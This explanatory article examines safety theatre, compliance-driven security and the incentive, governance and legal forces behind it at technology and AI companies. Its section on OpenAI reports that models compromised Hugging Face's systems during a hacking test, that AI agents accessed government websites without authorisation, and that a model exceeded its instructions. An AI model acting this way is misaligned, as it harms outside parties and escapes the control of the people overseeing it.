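# Safety theatre and compliance-driven security at technology companies

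## What safety theatre is and how to tell it from protection

Safety theatre is work that makes a company or its products look safe while doing little to reduce risk. The term broadens "security theatre", which the American cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier coined in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Schneier had airports and office lobbies in mind, but the pattern also occurs in technology companies. Large ones employ people to protect data, keep users from harm and, more recently, test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some of that work stops attacks and prevents injuries, while some mostly produces evidence that the company did what a law, a customer or an insurer required. The two can look alike from outside, and sometimes even to the people doing the work.

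### Schneier's definition and its revision

*Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines security theatre as measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". One example is the guard who checks photo IDs in an office lobby, since nobody has explained how confirming that a visitor owns an ID card stops an attack. Another is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with no bullets in their guns. By contrast, *Don't Fear the TSA Cutting Airport Security* (Schneier, 2018) names stronger cockpit doors and passengers who had learned that they must fight back as two changes that did make flying safer. Neither is conspicuous, and in Schneier's view the best defences against terrorism, such as investigation and emergency response, are largely invisible.

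In 2007 he described theatre by its purpose, as security designed primarily to make people feel secure, but in 2009 he described it by its effect. The two descriptions can disagree about the same measure, because something chosen for show may happen to work and a sincere effort may do nothing. Effect is the better guide for judging a company, since outsiders can sometimes measure it but can rarely see a motive.

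The 2007 version comes from *In Praise of Security Theater*, in which Schneier (2007) partly took back his contempt for security theatre. He described a maternity ward that fitted newborns with electronic ankle tags to prevent abduction. The United States had seen about 233 such abductions in 22 years, against some 4 million births a year, a risk of about 1 in 375,000. He thought the tags were there mainly to reassure mothers, and were a sensible purchase. The mothers were more frightened than the facts warranted, and a cheap measure brought their fear into line with the actual risk. He made the same case for tamper-resistant medicine packaging, which a poisoner can defeat with a syringe.

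The concession holds only where people are more afraid than the risk warrants. Once their fear matches the risk, more theatre makes them feel safer than they are, and Schneier wrote that politicians and corporations usually use it that way. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reported a further objection from a member of Schneier's audience: if the threat grows, people stay reassured and underestimate the danger. Customers of an online service would struggle to notice such a change because they see the login page but not the attacks on it.

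Theatre can also deter weak attackers. Schneier (2005) said that where real surveillance cameras are common, a fake one works as well and costs less, until too many people use fakes and criminals adapt. In *Why Vaccine Cards Are So Easily Forged*, Schneier (2022) admitted that he could easily fake a paper vaccine card but still thought the cards useful, because a public-health rule succeeds if most people follow it. So a measure is not necessarily theatre just because a determined person can get round it. Stopping most people may be enough where harm adds up one person at a time, but it is worth much less where a single intruder can copy the whole customer database.

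Two later terms apply the idea to AI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) describes ethics washing as a company treating ethics as an asset for its reputation, not as a binding constraint, while managers go on making the real decisions around product plans and release dates. Safetywashing, the title of a 2022 forum post by Adam Scholl, is the same thing with safety in place of ethics. Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023) gives the example of a safety team that a company features in the media but gives little power.

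### Who does what in a large technology company

Titles and reporting lines vary, but the division of labour is usually something like this.

| Who | Main job | What usually counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product teams | Build features and release them | More users, more use, more revenue, launches on time |
| Security chief (often "chief information security officer") | Keeps intruders out of the company's systems and data | No serious breach, audits passed |
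| Trust and safety | Limits the harm users do to one another through the product, such as fraud or harassment | Abuse found and removed, quick responses |
| Legal and compliance | Works out what laws and contracts require, and keeps proof that the company did it | No fines, no missed deadlines |
| Internal audit | Checks whether other departments follow company policy | Audits completed, problems closed |
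| Board of directors | Appoints the chief executive and oversees risk on behalf of shareholders | The long-run value of the company |

Safety functions are teams whose job is to reduce harm from the company's products or systems. They include security, privacy, and trust and safety teams. AI developers also have teams that test models.

Staff on the product side gain most directly from growth. Their bonuses and promotions commonly depend on user numbers or revenue, and sales staff earn commission. Chief executives and directors also gain, because they typically receive a good part of their pay in shares. Security, legal, and trust and safety staff seldom have growth targets, but many hold shares, and their budgets come from executives who do have such targets. Internal audit is the furthest removed from these incentives, at least where it reports to a committee of the board and not to the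 managers whose work it checks.

Safety theatre can result without anyone in the table lying. *Rational Astrologies and Security* (Kelsey and Schneier, 2025) describes one way this happens, using Randy Steve Waldman's term "rational astrology" for something people treat as though it works, for social or institutional reasons, whatever the evidence. For example, a manager buys the best-known security product because nobody will blame them for choosing it. A company enforces complicated password rules on a server that stores passwords in plain text, where complexity adds little protection. Antivirus software remains a requirement because no one wants to risk their career by arguing that it is obsolete.

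Kelsey and Schneier trace security theatre and rational astrologies to different causes. Security theatre in the strict sense often arises because the audience knows too little to judge the measure, so appearance is enough. Rational astrologies often come from what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which the person who makes a choice does not bear its consequences. If an attack succeeds, an employee who followed the standard has a defence that someone who argued for a better but unfamiliar measure would lack. They add that many of these habits do work, since conspicuous failure would bring pressure to drop them, though that is not why people adopted them.

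### The letter and the spirit of a rule

Compliance means doing what a law, contract or standard requires and being able to prove it. A company meets each requirement with one or more controls, which are specific safeguards such as disk encryption or a quarterly review of who has access to which systems. Security becomes compliance-driven when the company chooses and judges its controls by whether they satisfy a rule or pass an audit rather than by whether they stop attacks.

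Many companies require every employee to complete security training once a year. The training is meant to reduce the number of employees who fall for tricks such as phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that lures the reader into clicking a harmful link or typing a password into a fake page. But the rule only requires a completion date within the past 365 days, so an employee who lets the videos play in a background window and guesses the quiz answers has still met the letter of the rule. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) observes that counting completed courses measures compliance with a training policy, not awareness.

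*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) examined both compliance with a training requirement and the training's effect at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system that sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months of 2023. On average, 83.7% of staff were up to date with the annual course when a test email arrived, so the hospital was mostly meeting the requirement. Yet there was no detectable difference in clicking between employees who had finished the course in the past month and those who had finished it more than a year before. The odds of clicking fell by about 0.2% for every additional 30 days since the course. That change is too small to tell from chance, and if the course helped, the odds would be expected to rise as time passed.

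This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Every employee had to take the course, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. If the course gave everyone a small, permanent improvement, employees trained recently and those trained long ago would look the same. Ho and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which the benefit wore off within one to five months. They also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, though these organisations may also have been more careful in other ways.

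### What would have happened without the measure?

That question is the most useful test of whether a measure is theatre, and the hospital's other experiment is a good example of how to answer it. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing link normally landed on a page of advice. For the experiment, the hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups. Four got different versions of the advice, and the fifth, which served as the untrained comparison, got only a "page not found" error. Across ten test emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one.

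The training had a small effect, probably in part because more than half of the sessions on the advice pages ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click the link in a later phishing test. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the exercise taught them anything or whether careful people are more likely to finish exercises.

HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that the researchers would rather see the effort go into two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to open an account, and into password managers that work only on the correct web address. Such a manager fills in nothing on a look-alike site, so it protects an employee who is tired and has already been fooled. It does not protect against malicious email attachments, so the test has to specify who is being protected and against what. Disk encryption, for example,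 protects the data on a stolen laptop but does not stop an intruder who has logged in with a stolen password.

Safety theatre may also protect the company itself. Schneier noted that a jury can decide a lawsuit against a hospital partly on feeling, and that theatre then gives the hospital real security against the suit. A file of training records may do the same for a technology company after a breach. Its customers may be no safer, or even worse off if the records used up money that would have paid for something effective.

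Most decisions inside a company have no control group. For a single product launch, the nearest substitute is to compare the plan before the safety review with what the company released, and to ask who changed it and why. This can establish whether a safety team changed a decision, but not whether the change reduced the risk, which is sometimes impossible to know. Judging that is even harder for AI. A reader of *Beware safety-washing* objected that outsiders can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is difficult to show that a company is doing it wrong.

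### Signs an outsider can look for

How much a company talks about safety is a poor sign of how well it protects people. Wilfley and colleagues counted 64 uses of "safe" and related words in articles on OpenAI's website in 2022 and 687 in 2024. These counts cannot show whether OpenAI held back or altered any release.

A launch that the company delayed or changed after a safety review is much closer to direct evidence. But launches slip for many reasons, such as unfinished code, and a company can later attribute the delay to safety. A review that rarely delays anything may still work well, because engineers who know what the reviewers will reject may fix it months earlier.

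The power to refuse is similarly hard to judge. Some companies have a release gate, which means a product cannot ship until a named person or team approves it. The gate means little if the approver reports to the executive who wants the launch, or if that executive can overrule the approver without giving reasons. It helps to know how often the approver has refused, but three years without a refusal could mean either that the products were sound or that the approver has stopped trying.

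Budgets are easier to compare than the other signs but are probably the least informative. Theatre can also be expensive. Ho and colleagues describe phishing training of the kind they tested as a multi-billion-dollar industry. A cut in spending can mislead too, since a team may have replaced a manual check with a cheaper and better automatic one.

The last sign is outcomes, meaning whether the company measures harm and not just activity. This sign is the closest to the test, but it is easy to misread because a company that reports few breaches may not be finding them. According to techpartner.news, Schneier said that industry bosses keep asking for data that doesn't exist because victims don't report attacks or don't know about them.

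Large datasets can also mislead. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between employees, some of whom click more whatever happens to them. A manager could wrongly attribute it to the training page that everyone saw after clicking. After adjusting for the differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the page still raised the chance of clicking on the next test email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

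The choice of test email can distort the figures even more. At the San Diego hospital, 30.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about vacation policy and 1.8% on one about an Outlook password. A security team that sent the vacation email one quarter and the password email the next could report a large drop in click rates even if employees had learned nothing.

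## Why growth crowds out safety work

A manager can neglect safety without deciding to if growth is better rewarded and the two compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the general problem of an employer who wants several things from one employee but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and concentrate on what the test covered, and argued that a fixed salary would be better. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her rating.

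### A manager with two tasks

A simple version of the model fits a product manager who divides effort between growth, g, and safety, s. The company pays b for each unit of growth effort and c for each unit of safety effort, where "pay" includes promotion and praise as well as money. The effort costs the manager

½g² + ½s² + kgs

The squared terms mean each extra unit of work is more tiring than the last. The constant k, here between 0 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of work compete. The higher it is, the more tiring safety work becomes with each hour spent on growth.

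The manager picks the g and s that give the largest reward after subtracting this cost. At that point one more unit of either kind of work earns exactly what it costs:

b = g + ks

c = s + kg

Putting g = b − ks into the second equation gives c = s + kb − k²s, and therefore

s = (c − kb) / (1 − k²)

Effort cannot be negative, so the manager does no safety work when c ≤ kb. The results below use k = 0.5.

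| Reward for growth (b) | Reward for safety (c) | Growth effort (g) | Safety effort (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.13 |

Between the first row and the second, the company raised the reward for growth by a fifth and left the reward for safety unchanged. Its executives could truthfully say that they value safety as much as ever, yet the manager has stopped working on it. To restore the manager's earlier effort, they would have to raise c to 0.7.

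These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on k being positive. Some safety work helps growth. Automated tests, for instance, can catch security faults and let engineers release features faster. In that case k is negative, so a bigger reward for growth produces more safety effort. With k = −0.5 and the rewards in the first row, safety effort would be about 1.47. The model therefore predicts neglect only of safety work that competes with growth, such as a review that delays a launch.

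### Paying for proof of safety

The company in this example can see how much safety work the manager does. Companies more often see only proof of the work, such as a signed review or a completed checklist. Suppose the company gives a reward of c for proof and none for actual protection, and that proof, protection and growth all compete for the manager's time with k = 0.5. When c is 0.6, a manager who cares only about the rewards produces 0.13 units of proof and no protection. Raising c to 0.9 increases proof to 0.53 and leaves protection at zero.

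The effect on a conscientious manager is worse. Suppose this manager values protection for its own sake at 0.6 per unit. If the company also pays 0.6 per unit for proof, the manager puts 0.1 units of effort into each. Once the reward for proof reaches 0.8, protection falls to zero, because the added paperwork makes any further work harder than protection is worth to the manager. A company that pays more for proof of safety can therefore lose protection it was getting without paying for it.

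Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed the case of a homeowner who hires a builder. They proved that if the work is worthless without some quality the homeowner cannot measure, and the builder can shift effort freely between tasks, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put no effort into that quality. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum. This result assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

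They also considered weaker incentives and different job descriptions. When nobody can measure safety but the manager does some safety work without being rewarded for it, their formula sets the best reward for growth at the value of growth to the company minus k times the value of safety to the company. If the two are equally valuable and k is 0.5, the company should pay half of what growth is worth to it, and less if measured growth depends partly on luck and the manager dislikes risk. The company can instead give the measurable tasks to one employee and the unmeasurable ones to another, with stronger incentives for the first. This resembles the usual split between product and safety teams, but it doesn't remove the conflict, since a safety team may find a fault that only the product engineers can fix.

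### Rare incidents

Serious incidents are too rare for an employer to judge safety work by its results. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of an incident each year if its manager skips the safety work. The chance of three years without an incident is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%. A manager who skips the work and leaves the role after three years will probably have a good record, and a successor will inherit the risk.

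If safety work halves a system's risk of an incident from 2% to 1% a year, a careful manager who does the work has a 97% chance of three years without an incident, compared with about 94% for a careless manager who skips it. A boss who initially thought the manager was equally likely to be careful or careless should, after three years without an incident, put the chance that the manager is careful at just under 51%. The company can learn more from 100 such systems, where it would expect about two incidents a year without the work and one with it, but it would need several years of records to be confident that the difference was not luck.

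### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose each incident does $100 million of damage. Cutting the yearly risk of an incident from 2% to 1% is then worth $1 million a year. But if the company bears only a fifth of the damage and its users bear the rest, the same work is worth $200,000 a year to the company. A safety programme costing $500,000 a year would be worthwhile for the company and its users combined but would lose the company money, so even a chief executive who understood the risk perfectly might refuse to fund it.

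Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical faults do. He thought it rational for software companies to release early and fix security later in markets where the first product to gain a large following tends to keep it. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), which he wrote with Tyler Moore, compares how American and British banks handled cash-machine fraud. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that the system was secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attributed this to British staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take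 complaints seriously, though a comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* applies the same economics to AI. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it may do them, but the general public has no contract with it and can't charge it for the risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected AI to create unusually large harms and benefits for the public, and gave that as a reason for changing how its board works.

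### Gradual drift

Companies usually lower their safety gradually rather than in a single decision. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as moving within three limits: bankruptcy, more work than its staff will accept, and an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the organisation towards an accident. People can usually tell when money is short or the workload is too high, but they often cannot see how close they are to an accident, especially where several layers of protection overlap and losing one has no immediate effect. An engineer who skips a security review to meet a deadline will probably see nothing go wrong, and the shorter process may become normal.

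The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets that the design did not allow for. The shuttle had come back safely each time, and NASA and its contractor came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The evening before the launch, the contractor's engineers argued against flying in unusually cold weather, and their managers overruled them. In Vaughan's account, the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, so an auditor checking for broken rules would have found little.

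Rasmussen and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters. Organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves are mostly missing from this kind of evidence, so drift may lead to accidents less often than the famous cases suggest.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

Changing one manager's bonus does little if the board and shareholders want growth above all. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit shareholders' power over the board. Each is now a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

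OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. It later promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that came closer to safely building AI of roughly human ability. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, this promise was the main safety demand of Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, Amodei discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival.

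OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, while most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The board's greatest power, its legal right to dismiss Altman, had little effect once the staff threatened to leave. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concern about AI safety, so the episode did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous product.

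OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, the original plan would have left an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate charity with no explicit link to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. Under the final terms, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

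These are substantial legal powers, but the same people hold many of the seats on both boards. The terms required at least two nonprofit directors from outside the commercial board within a year. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was already one, and OpenAI appears to have met the requirement by adding the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. Altman or a delegate still makes ordinary release decisions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

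OpenAI changed important decisions in 2026. In July its models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). In September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes that delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the nonprofit's committee. The committee may have influenced the decision in private, but the public evidence suggests that the company's own staff prompted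 it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust is a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of stock with no economic value that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They are supposed to influence the company through directors who owe their seats to the Trust and so can risk displeasing shareholders, for example by voting to hold back a model.

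The Trust must also receive notice of certain major actions. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) mentions the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one of them in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

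Several other groups can limit the Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale that November, gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for one of the four board seats the Trust fills and put the matter to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust's original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent.

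The trustees' independence is also open to question. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the company's leaders, though there is nothing improper in taking one.

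The Trust's known decisions are mostly appointments. By October 2026 three of its directors were in place, and its fourth seat had been empty since May. Two of the three, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The Trust is not publicly known to have delayed or altered a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement that decisions about releases go to the board. Executives may still avoid proposals that the Trust's directors would reject, but outsiders cannot check this.

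### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Some writers on AI policy doubt that any company structure can withstand commercial pressure. They point out that only large technology companies and very rich investors can provide the computing power needed to train the most capable models. These backers expect a return, so if they thought a developer might refuse to release a finished model for ethical reasons, they would do better to fund a less cautious rival. A developer that wants to keep training such models must therefore act like a profit-maximiser, whatever its founders believe, and its safety structures will last only as long as they barely reduce profits.

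OpenAI's history fits this argument well. Microsoft secured its veto when it invested, and in November 2023 it offered jobs to Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to staff about coordinating a pause with other developers.

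Anthropic's share sale is harder to reconcile with the claim about investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public purpose might lead some investors to value its shares less. But Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. Investors supplied this money even though ordinary shareholders would have little say and the directors could put the mission ahead of returns. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83.

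The buyers may have expected the Trust never to cost them much. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. Suppliers also have influence that does not depend on votes. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and had agreed to provide up to another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion, supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. The evidence suggests that backers limit how much a company can give up for safety, but it does not show that they prevent it from giving up anything. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence against that stronger claim, although pausing training also frees computing power for paying customers.

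The argument is weakest where safety is good for business. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A bank would not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix this behaviour. Customers who pay for security raise c in the model, but only for qualities they can recognise. Anderson and Moore argued that insecure software dominated the market because most buyers could not tell it from secure software. Buyers who ask for evidence of security may end up paying for the evidence without being better protected.

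Concern for reputation encourages safety work most when the harm is conspicuous and easy to trace, as it was at Hugging Face. It is a much weaker incentive when stolen data turns up years later and nobody knows which company lost it. Even when the public finds out, the manager who skipped the work may have left.

Legal liability can protect people who never bought anything from the company. If a court made the company in the earlier example pay for the full $100 million of damage, the $500,000 safety programme would save it $1 million a year. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, a situation that worries many people about advanced AI. The deterrent effect also depends on whether courts require real protection or accept paperwork.

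## How a rule becomes a formality

Paperwork can replace protection without anyone intending it. For example, a company that runs a photo-sharing app might be subject to a law that requires companies to assess the risks to users before launching a new feature and to take reasonable steps to reduce them.

In the first year, two safety employees spend three weeks with the engineers building video calls. They realise that adult strangers could call children, and the engineers change the default setting so that only a user's contacts can call. But the company makes about 200 launches a year, and spending three weeks on each would take 600 weeks. Its lawyers also want the records to look alike in case a regulator asks for them. So the company turns the questions from the early assessments into a form with 12 fields, including one for whether the feature collects new personal data.

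By the third year, the form is built into the software engineers use to release code, and nothing can go out until a product manager ticks a box marked "risk assessment complete". Managers learn which answers cause delays, and many start from a copy of the last approved form. The safety staff now check only that every field has an answer.

A company starts using address books it already holds to suggest friends to its users. In the assessment before launch, the product manager truthfully answers that the feature collects no new data. The feature then shows a man the new account of a former partner who had moved away to escape him. When the regulator investigates, the company can produce a completed assessment for every launch that year.

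Each change had a sensible reason, and the form probably caught some problems that two busy people would have missed. But it replaced the conversation in which someone might have thought of the former partner. Sociologists described this kind of change in schools, hospitals and personnel departments decades before the photo-sharing app existed.

### Looking responsible

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a responsible organisation. The paper set out to explain why organisations kept adding these structures, supposedly to coordinate their work, when researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow them. The structures bring legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept the organisation as competent and proper. Legitimacy makes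 it easier to borrow money and harder for critics to allege negligence, whether or not the structures work.

Once the public expects employers to manage safety, a company needs a safety department and written safety rules. A No Smoking sign helps protect the company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the ban. Economic forecasts can protect managers in a similar way. If their plans fail, they can point to the forecasts as proof that they made decisions carefully, even if nobody read them.

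General rules often fit particular work badly, and a manager who inspected closely would record every mismatch. Organisations therefore tend to keep the formal structure but let daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They delegate to professionals, set vague goals and count activity instead of results. For example, a hospital may record treatments but ignore cure rates. Accreditors and government agencies often accept this, because taking credentials at face value is more predictable than inspecting. At the photo-sharing company, a reviewer who compared the forms with the finished features might create evidence against the company, so nobody there has much reason to ask for this.

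Meyer and Rowan expected rules to become formalities more often in some settings than in others. A company has to perform well to survive when customers can inspect and judge its product, as they can with a car. Software buyers can judge how quickly an app loads but rarely how secure it is, so the theory should fit security better than speed.

### Policies that nobody follows and policies that do not work

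*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. A policy–practice gap exists when an organisation does not do what its policy requires, for example when a product manager ticks the boxes on a form without assessing anything. A means–ends gap exists when the organisation follows the policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose, for example when the manager honestly completes a form that leaves out the main danger.

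James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) studied large American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Many did not carry out the plans, and this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. An outsider can find this kind of policy–practice gap by comparing a company's announcement with its accounts. Similarly, an auditor at the photo-sharing company could pick 20 launches and ask for their forms.

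A means–ends gap is harder to see because the forms look the same whether or not they prevent harm. To find out whether they do, the auditor would need to run an experiment like the San Diego hospital's and let some launches go ahead without the form. The people doing the work also have little reason to suspect a problem, since they are following the policy and may be working hard at it.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that closing one gap can widen the other. He discusses sustainability labels for products such as timber and fish, whose producers' practices are hard for outsiders to observe and whose effects are hard to measure. Label designers who worry about cheating write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. More producers then comply, but they have less freedom to deal with local conditions that the rules do not fit.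 Similarly, a regulator that fined the photo-sharing company for every blank field would get more complete forms, but perhaps less thought about each feature.

Wijen suggests designing rules with the whole problem in mind, encouraging companies to adopt the goal as their own, and writing special rules for unusual settings. He expects these measures to reduce the conflict but not remove it. His argument is theoretical, and he cites mixed evidence on whether sustainability standards work.

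Bromley and Powell thought means–ends gaps were becoming more common because outsiders increasingly demand transparency and proof. Organisations respond by adding internal departments and repeatedly reforming themselves, often with resources they would otherwise spend on their main goals. In *Decoupling revisited* (2012), Bromley, Hwang and Powell looked for both gaps in a random sample of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first, often because a funder required one. Some lacked the skills to carry out their plans. Others planned routinely but struggled to connect the planning to their mission.

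A gap between policy and practice does not prove bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps were intentional, while others emerged when local offices responded without coordinating.

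### How companies shape the law they obey

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how a company's own procedures can change what a law means in court. She studied the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work but does not define it or tell judges how to recognise it. Lawyers and personnel managers had to work out what companies should do, and they tended to treat the law as a lawsuit risk. They created equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, which colleagues at other companies copied.

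An employee with a complaint then usually took it to a company officer, not to a judge. In-house staff decided what counted as discrimination, and could treat sexism as a clash of personalities. If the employee sued, the company's lawyers presented its internal procedures as evidence that it had obeyed the law. Judges at first only mentioned the procedures, then began to treat them as relevant evidence, and eventually some accepted their existence as proof of compliance. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations that have to obey it.

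The Supreme Court encouraged the process in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) by giving employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. Some judges did not examine these procedures closely, although the "reasonable care" requirement could have led them to. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy instructed her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court remarked that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the company, even though it acknowledged both defects.

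Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, measured how often judges deferred to a policy or procedure in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated the policy or procedure as evidence that no discrimination had occurred, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it did not. Deference increased over the period. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found it in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999.

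Krieger and colleagues also examined how deference related to who won. With other factors held constant, the odds that the employee won anything were about two-thirds lower for each policy or procedure to which the judge deferred. With one instance of deference, an even chance of winning something would fall to about 25%. The drop was almost as large as when a judge examined the policy and found it adequate.

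These figures do not prove that deference decided the cases, since a judge who had already sided with the employer might cite its policies to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues thought this could not explain the whole pattern, because it held among opinions by the same judge and in a type of ruling where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. They added that the cause matters less than it seems, because employers who read such rulings will conclude that ineffective policies can protect them.

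Other judges did look closely. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the employer said it had refused to promote a woman because her husband also worked there and it had a rule against nepotism. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives it employed, and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway.

### Privacy law at technology companies

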